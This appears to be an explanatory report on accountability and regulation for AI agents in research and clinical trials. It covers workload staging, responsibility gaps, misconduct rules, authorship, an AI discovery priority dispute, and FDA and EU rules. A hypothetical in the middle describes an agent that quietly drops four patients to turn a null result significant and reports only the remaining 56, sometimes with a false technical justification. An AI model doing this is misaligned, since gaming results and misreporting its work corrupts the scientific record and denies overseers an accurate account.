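The trial office's follow-ups can show how staff time changes from stage to stage. Suppose the office sends 50 a week and a coordinator takes 12 minutes to write each one. Comparing the agent's draft with the coordinator's takes 6 minutes, approving a draft takes 4, and rewriting a bad one takes 12. One draft in ten needs rewriting. In the last two stages, the agent sends 40 routine messages a week by itself and a person approves the other ten.

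| Stage | What staff do each week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | Write 50 messages | 10.0 |
| Run beside people | Write 50 messages and compare 50 drafts | 15.0 |
| Approve every action | Check 50 drafts and rewrite 5 | 4.3 |
| Act within limits | Check 10 drafts, rewrite 1, and skim 40 sent messages for 2 minutes each | 2.2 |
| Audit by sample | Check 10 drafts, rewrite 1, and audit 5 sent messages for 6 minutes each | 1.4 |

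The first stage takes more work than having no agent, so an office that expects immediate savings will be tempted to skip it. The six weeks of silent running add 30 hours. If the office also spends 80 hours on the initial set-up and tests, and a 40-hour week on each of two model changes, the extra work in the first year comes to 190 hours.

If the first two stages last six weeks each, the third 12 weeks and the last 26, the later stages save about 350 hours. The office gains roughly 160 hours in the first year, or four weeks of one person's work, and about 350 hours in each later year. These figures exclude the price of the software and the harm from any bad message that gets through.

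The work also needs different people at different times. The coordinator who knows the task is most important in the first two stages, because only someone who knows the sites can explain why a draft is wrong. A technical colleague has to maintain the agent's account, tests and log throughout. A third person, who may come from another team, does the audits, which take only half an hour a week.

*The Integrator Advantage* proposes a 90-day plan for a company's first agent. That is realistic for an office with 50 cases a week, which would finish the first two stages in 12 weeks. An office with ten cases a week would need 60 weeks for the same stages. Even if it moved as fast as the larger office, it would lose about 95 hours in the first year, because setting up the agent and adapting it to new models take just as long for a small office. It would do better to share an agent with other offices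 or keep writing its own reminders.

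## Who is accountable, and which rules apply?

The people and organisations that use an agent remain accountable for its work. An agent can't be the author of a paper, hold a grant or act as a trial's investigator, and punishing it would achieve nothing. It is harder to decide who is at fault when an agent makes a mistake that nobody notices. Most of the rules that apply to such cases don't mention agents.

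### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when someone suffers harm and no person can fairly bear full responsibility for it. Hosseini and colleagues argue that heavy reliance on agents could create such gaps in research:

1. An agent makes an error that causes harm, for example by leading to a bad public-health policy.
2. The agent isn't responsible, because it has no moral agency.
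3. The people overseeing it are fully responsible only if they had enough training, knew its limits and were able to check its work.
4. Some of them won't meet these conditions, and some results may be too complicated for anyone to check.
5. In those cases, nobody is fully responsible.

Even if every step is right, someone may still be partly responsible. A strong objection to the third step is that ignorance excuses people only if it isn't their own fault. A laboratory head who lets an untrained student run an agent on patient data can't use the student's lack of training as an excuse. Whoever deploys an agent without adequate checks is responsible for that choice and for the harm it foreseeably causes.

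Hosseini and colleagues compare researchers who rely too much on agents with Tesla drivers who crash while using driving assistance. Courts hold people responsible for such crashes. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned about two-thirds of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver, who had been using Tesla's Autopilot, and one-third to Tesla.

The FDA has also held a drug manufacturer accountable for relying on AI, sending it a warning letter in April 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), the company had used an AI tool to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. When investigators found gaps in its process validation, its representatives allegedly said they hadn't known about the requirements because the AI hadn't flagged them.

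The reply doesn't cover every case, because sometimes nobody is to blame for an error. A laboratory could validate its agent thoroughly, review every exclusion and still publish an error that no expert would have spotted, even though nobody made a bad choice. The same happens with human errors and faulty instruments, and scientists deal with it by correcting the record.

A more troubling gap can arise when many people share the work. The supplier tells customers to verify the output, the university assumes the supplier has tested the model, and the laboratory assumes the university wouldn't have bought a bad product. If each assumption is reasonable, each person may bear only a little of the blame for a large harm. The blame can also fall on the wrong person. If a postdoc is given ten minutes to check 400 patients, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that workload.

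It helps to separate blame from the duty to put things right. Blame depends on what people knew and chose, but an institution can give someone the duty to correct a paper or warn patients even if that person did nothing wrong. This ensures that someone always has to act, though it leaves the philosophical problem of blame unsolved.

### Should each team have an AI guarantor?

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams could add an "AI guarantor" or AI-validation expert, so that one contributor is responsible for the integrity of AI-assisted work. Some medical journals already ask for a guarantor who accepts responsibility for the whole study. Naming one person would help most when team members would otherwise assume that someone else had checked the work.

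However, one person can't check everything. If a guarantor covers five projects that each produce three analyses a week, and a proper review takes three hours, the reviews alone would take 45 hours a week. The other authors may also check less carefully because they know the guarantor will sign off on the work. If the guarantor is a junior programmer with no power to delay a paper, the role mainly provides someone to blame.

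The guarantor may not know the biology either. The experts whom Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed said that technical teams can't be solely accountable for an agent, and that the people responsible for the work and its governance should share accountability. In a laboratory, those people would include the biologist who knows where the samples came from.

The proposal is worth trying if the guarantor vouches for the process and the authors remain accountable for the findings. The guarantor could confirm that the agent passed its tests for this context of use, that a person reviewed every exclusion, and that the team kept the trajectory. The guarantor would need protected time and the authority to stop a submission. Hosseini and colleagues don't go into this much detail, and they offer no evidence that guarantors reduce errors.

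### An agent drops four samples

Suppose a postdoc asks an agent whether a gene's activity predicts which of 60 patients will respond to a cancer drug. The agent finds no association. It then raises the quality threshold, which removes four patients, and repeats the test. The p-value is now 0.03. The agent's report describes 56 patients who passed quality control. The postdoc writes the paper, the principal investigator (PI) approves it and a journal publishes it. A year later, a reader asks what happened to the other four patients.

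The US misconduct rule for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes NIH, covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Falsification includes omitting data so that the research record misrepresents the research, which is what happened here. But a finding of misconduct also requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and departed significantly from accepted practice in the field. Honest error doesn't count. Since the agent isn't a person, investigators would have to ask what the postdoc and the PI knew and did.

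Institutions have had to follow the revised rule since January 2026. It defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The table shows how a committee might apply this definition to the postdoc.

| What the postdoc knew and did | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| Saw in the log that the agent removed the patients after finding no association, and said nothing | Knowing misconduct |
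| Had caught the agent dropping inconvenient samples before, but didn't open the log or ask why 60 patients had become 56 | Probably reckless |
| Didn't know that agents do this, and only skimmed the report | Probably careless, but not misconduct |
| Checked the log, which gave a plausible but false technical reason for the exclusions | Honest error |

The wording gives researchers a reason to avoid learning about agents' faults, because those who don't know about a risk are harder to accuse of ignoring it. Knowing that AI makes mistakes in general may not be enough to support that accusation. An institution can remove this excuse by warning every user in writing that agents sometimes drop data or invent results.

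The accepted-practice test has a similar weakness. If most laboratories stop checking what their agents exclude, a researcher who doesn't check no longer departs from accepted practice. Scientific societies could prevent this by writing down what a competent check involves before skipping it becomes normal.

Relying on an agent's output without checking it is most clearly reckless when the researcher knows of the risk, the check is quick and an error could do serious harm. Comparing 56 with 60 takes seconds. Repeating a five-hour analysis by hand takes much more work, and a researcher who instead reruns it on a few datasets with known answers isn't indifferent to the risk.

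### Who has to act?

The paper needs correcting even if nobody committed misconduct. The postdoc should restore the four patients, rerun the analysis, and tell her co-authors and the journal. The PI shares this duty as an author. If the PI set a deadline that left no time to read the log, the PI deserves more of the blame.

The institution has to assess the allegation, secure the records and, if there is enough evidence, investigate. It is normally the legal recipient of an NIH grant, so NIH could ask it to return money. If the institution supplied the agent without testing it or keeping its logs, it also contributed to the error and has an interest in blaming the postdoc, so it should bring in outside investigators.

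The supplier doesn't fall under the misconduct rule just because a researcher used its software. Its duties come mainly from the contract. Standard terms for commercial AI services usually make customers responsible for checking the output and limit the supplier's liability. A large university may be able to negotiate better terms, such as requiring the supplier to report known faults and help with investigations.

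The journal can correct the paper, attach a warning or retract it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, advises editors to consider retraction when findings are unreliable, whether the cause is misconduct or honest error. Journals can't seize laboratory records, so they depend on the institution to find out what happened.

Liability for an injury is a separate matter. Suppose a company starts a trial because of the paper and the drug injures a participant. In a negligence case, a court would ask who owed the participant a duty of care, whether they took reasonable care, and whether any failure to do so caused the injury. The company and the trial's doctors should have examined the evidence themselves, so it would be hard to hold the postdoc liable.

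In the European Union, a new product liability directive treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. An injured person will have to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but won't have to prove negligence. The directive protects individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a laboratory whose agent deletes its measurements will still have to rely on its contract.

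### Authorship and disclosure

Medical journals generally don't accept an AI system as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires every author to contribute substantially, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. Software can't meet the last requirement. Authors must disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper, and describe it in the methods section if AI helped to collect or analyse data or produce figures.

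Journals' rules on AI use differ in the details. Nature's journals, for example, don't require authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing. The ICMJE also tells reviewers not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that can't guarantee confidentiality.

These rules settle who is responsible, but the disclosures they require can be uninformative. The postdoc could write "we used an AI agent for data analysis" without revealing the four missing patients. A useful disclosure would include the model's name and version, the number of analyses the agent ran, and every exclusion along with who approved it.

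### Who discovered the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of an unusual system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to CNN's reporting, carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours looking for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents picked out 3,500 and narrowed these down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and filed a report for people to review.

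Anthropic's scientists then analysed and tested the finding. They named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. Nobody has shown what the system does or that it can edit genes, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. He had used Claude regularly for the last three of those years and had shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about the system. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seem to confirm Claude's extensive involvement in his research, according to its report in The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

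According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the underlying enzyme, but claims credit for recognising the repeats beside it. Mestre says his group recognised the repeats more than a year ago. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. Both statements could be true, because Mestre hadn't published. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, which encourages openness but can disadvantage groups that take years to check their results.

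No established evidence shows that Anthropic used Mestre's work. The company says it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biologists can't read them. Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work, and he thinks it more plausible that people directed the search to a greater degree than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Claude could instead have learned about the enzymes from a published patent application, which would explain part of the overlap. A company Mestre had consulted for filed one covering the enzymes in 2023, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. The repeats are harder to explain this way, since Mestre's group apparently identified them later.

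Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases but haven't published their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and experts in the field. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees a real shift, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting. According to the published account, an agent noticed the pattern, but people chose where to look and established that it was worth testing, so "Claude-led" gives them too little credit.

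Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing the prompts and trajectories and letting an outside expert search the training data for Mestre's text. The expert should also check Mestre's account settings, because since autumn 2025 Anthropic's terms for personal accounts have allowed it to train on chats if the user's settings permit. Other laboratories should check these settings before they upload unpublished results, and keep dated records of their findings.

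Under US patent law, courts recognise only people as inventors, so a company can't patent an invention that no person conceived. This gives the company a reason to emphasise its scientists' role in patent applications and the agent's role in publicity.

### The rules by type of work

The table includes the good-practice rules for drug laboratories, trials and manufacturing, known collectively as GxP. Some of the documents are binding, while others are drafts or advice.

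| Work | Rule | Status | What it means for users of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying for grants | NIH notice on originality | In effect since September 2025 | AI must not substantially develop the application |
| Reviewing grants | NIH notice on peer review | Issued in 2023 | Reviewers may not use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques |
| Publishing papers | ICMJE recommendations | In use, with variations between journals | People are the authors and disclose their use of AI |
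| Reporting NIH-funded research | US misconduct rule | Revised version binding since January 2026 | People answer for intentional, knowing or reckless misconduct |
| Ethics review | US Common Rule | In force | IRB members make the decision |
| Running trials | ICH E6(R3) | Final; in effect in the EU since July 2025 | Sponsors and investigators remain responsible |
| Keeping regulated records | FDA's Part 11 | In force since 1997 | Systems need validation and audit trails |
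| Supporting drug decisions | FDA draft guidance | Draft of January 2025, not binding | Sponsors assess a model in seven steps |
| Developing drugs | FDA–EMA principles | Issued in January 2026, not binding | Ten broad principles apply |
| Making medicines in the EU | Annex 22 | Draft of July 2025 | Language models stay out of critical manufacturing |
| Using AI in the EU | AI Act | Partly in force | Systems built only for research are exempt |

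### Grant applications and peer review

NIH won't consider an application that AI has substantially developed, because it doesn't regard such an application as the applicant's original work. It also limits each PI to six applications a year, a cap it introduced after one PI submitted more than 40 in a single round. If NIH discovers improper use of AI after making an award, it can stop the funding or refer the case for a misconduct investigation.

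NIH accepts limited use of AI in grant applications but hasn't defined when an application counts as "substantially" developed by AI. An agent that checks a budget against the funding call would probably be acceptable, while one that writes the research aims probably wouldn't. An agent that drafts three paragraphs of background, which the applicant then rewrites, falls in between. An applicant could keep the drafts to show what they and the agent each contributed.

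Other funders are more permissive towards applicants. UK Research and Innovation, for example, lets them use generative AI if they do so responsibly, but it also bars assessors from using it. Both funders have good reason for this ban, since applications contain confidential ideas and applicants have been promised an expert's judgement.

### Clinical trials and electronic records

ICH E6(R3) is the current international standard for conducting clinical trials. It lets a trial's sponsor transfer work to a contractor and an investigator delegate tasks to staff, but the sponsor and investigator remain responsible. An agent fits best under these rules as a computerised system, which the sponsor or investigator must validate in proportion to its risk. If an agent treats a missing kidney test as normal and an ineligible patient enrols, the investigator can't name the agent as the decision-maker.

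Part 11 covers electronic records and signatures that the FDA's other rules require. It calls for validated systems and time-stamped audit trails that show who created, changed or deleted a record. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual. An agent that works under a scientist's login could create records that wrongly attribute its changes to her.

An audit trail of this kind might still not show the four dropped samples, because the agent left the patients' records intact and excluded them only from its calculation. A reviewer would need the agent's code and its earlier results to see what had happened.

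### The FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) concerns AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. One of its examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The company wants a model to identify participants at low risk, who could then go home after a dose without 24-hour monitoring in a clinic. The company would:

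1. define the question, which is who can safely go home;
2. define the context of use, including whether anything else informs the decision;
3. assess the risk, which is high because the model alone decides and a mistake could kill someone;
4. plan how to show that the model's output is credible;
5. carry out the plan;
6. document the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

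Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes a risk-based assessment of a model's output for a specific context of use. If the model isn't adequate, the company can test it further, add other evidence or safeguards, or abandon the model. These steps are sensible for agents too, but they don't cover which tools an agent may use or how it reached its answer.

The draft also leaves out much of the work that research agents do. It excludes drug discovery and some operational uses, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It therefore covers an agent that analyses trial data for an approval application, but not one that suggests a drug target.

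The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026. In July, the FDA's drug centre added AI to its guidance plans for that year, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have also agreed on ten principles for AI in drug development, including a clear context of use, good data governance and monitoring over the system's lifetime. The principles are too general to determine whether a particular agent is acceptable, but they may indicate what later rules will require. According to RAPS's *DIA*, officials from both agencies said in June 2026 that international collaboration was influencing their AI policies.

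### European rules on manufacturing and AI

The EU's draft Annex 22 is much more restrictive. In critical manufacturing work, which affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it rules out language models and permits only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. In less critical work, a qualified person must make sure the model's output is suitable. An agent could therefore draft a training document but couldn't decide whether a batch of vaccine is fit to use.

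This would exclude even an agent that outperformed the staff, but the rule is clear and inspectors could apply it easily. An agent could still write an ordinary program for checking batches, which people could then test and approve like any other software.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This probably covers a university's own agent for analysing gene activity, but probably not a general-purpose commercial agent, because its supplier also sells it for other work. The distinction may make little difference to most laboratories, since the Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, which don't include ordinary data analysis.

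The exemption wouldn't protect a hospital that moved its research agent into patient care, where the agent could count as a medical device. It also doesn't change privacy law or clinical trial rules. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### What the rules don't specify for agents

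Burugupalli and colleagues compared rules and standards including Part 11, ICH E6(R3), the FDA–EMA principles, Annex 22 and the AI Act. They found broad agreement on matching checks to risk, protecting data, controlling changes, overseeing suppliers and keeping auditable records. None of the documents set minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy, controlling its tools, reconstructing its trajectory or securing the handover of work between agents.

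The team has an interest in finding this gap because its own framework is meant to fill it. The gap's practical effect is also smaller than it sounds, because a sponsor is responsible for its trial whether or not the rules mention agents, and Annex 22 excludes language models from critical manufacturing.

The gap does matter in the case of the four missing patients, because the rules require accurate reporting but don't require the agent to stop before excluding a patient or to record that it first tested all 60. For now, the laboratory has to write both requirements into the agent's context of use and enforce them itself.

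US regulators have begun to consider agents in medical devices. In an August 2026 discussion paper, summarised by Mintz, the FDA rates a device's risk by how independently it acts and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The FDA suggests testing devices much as hospitals assess clinicians, with extra tests for agents that carry out several steps on their own. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator has released draft legislation to give the FDA new powers over AI. If the FDA extended the device approach to drug development, a company might have to show both that its agent's final answer is right and that the agent asks before excluding a patient.
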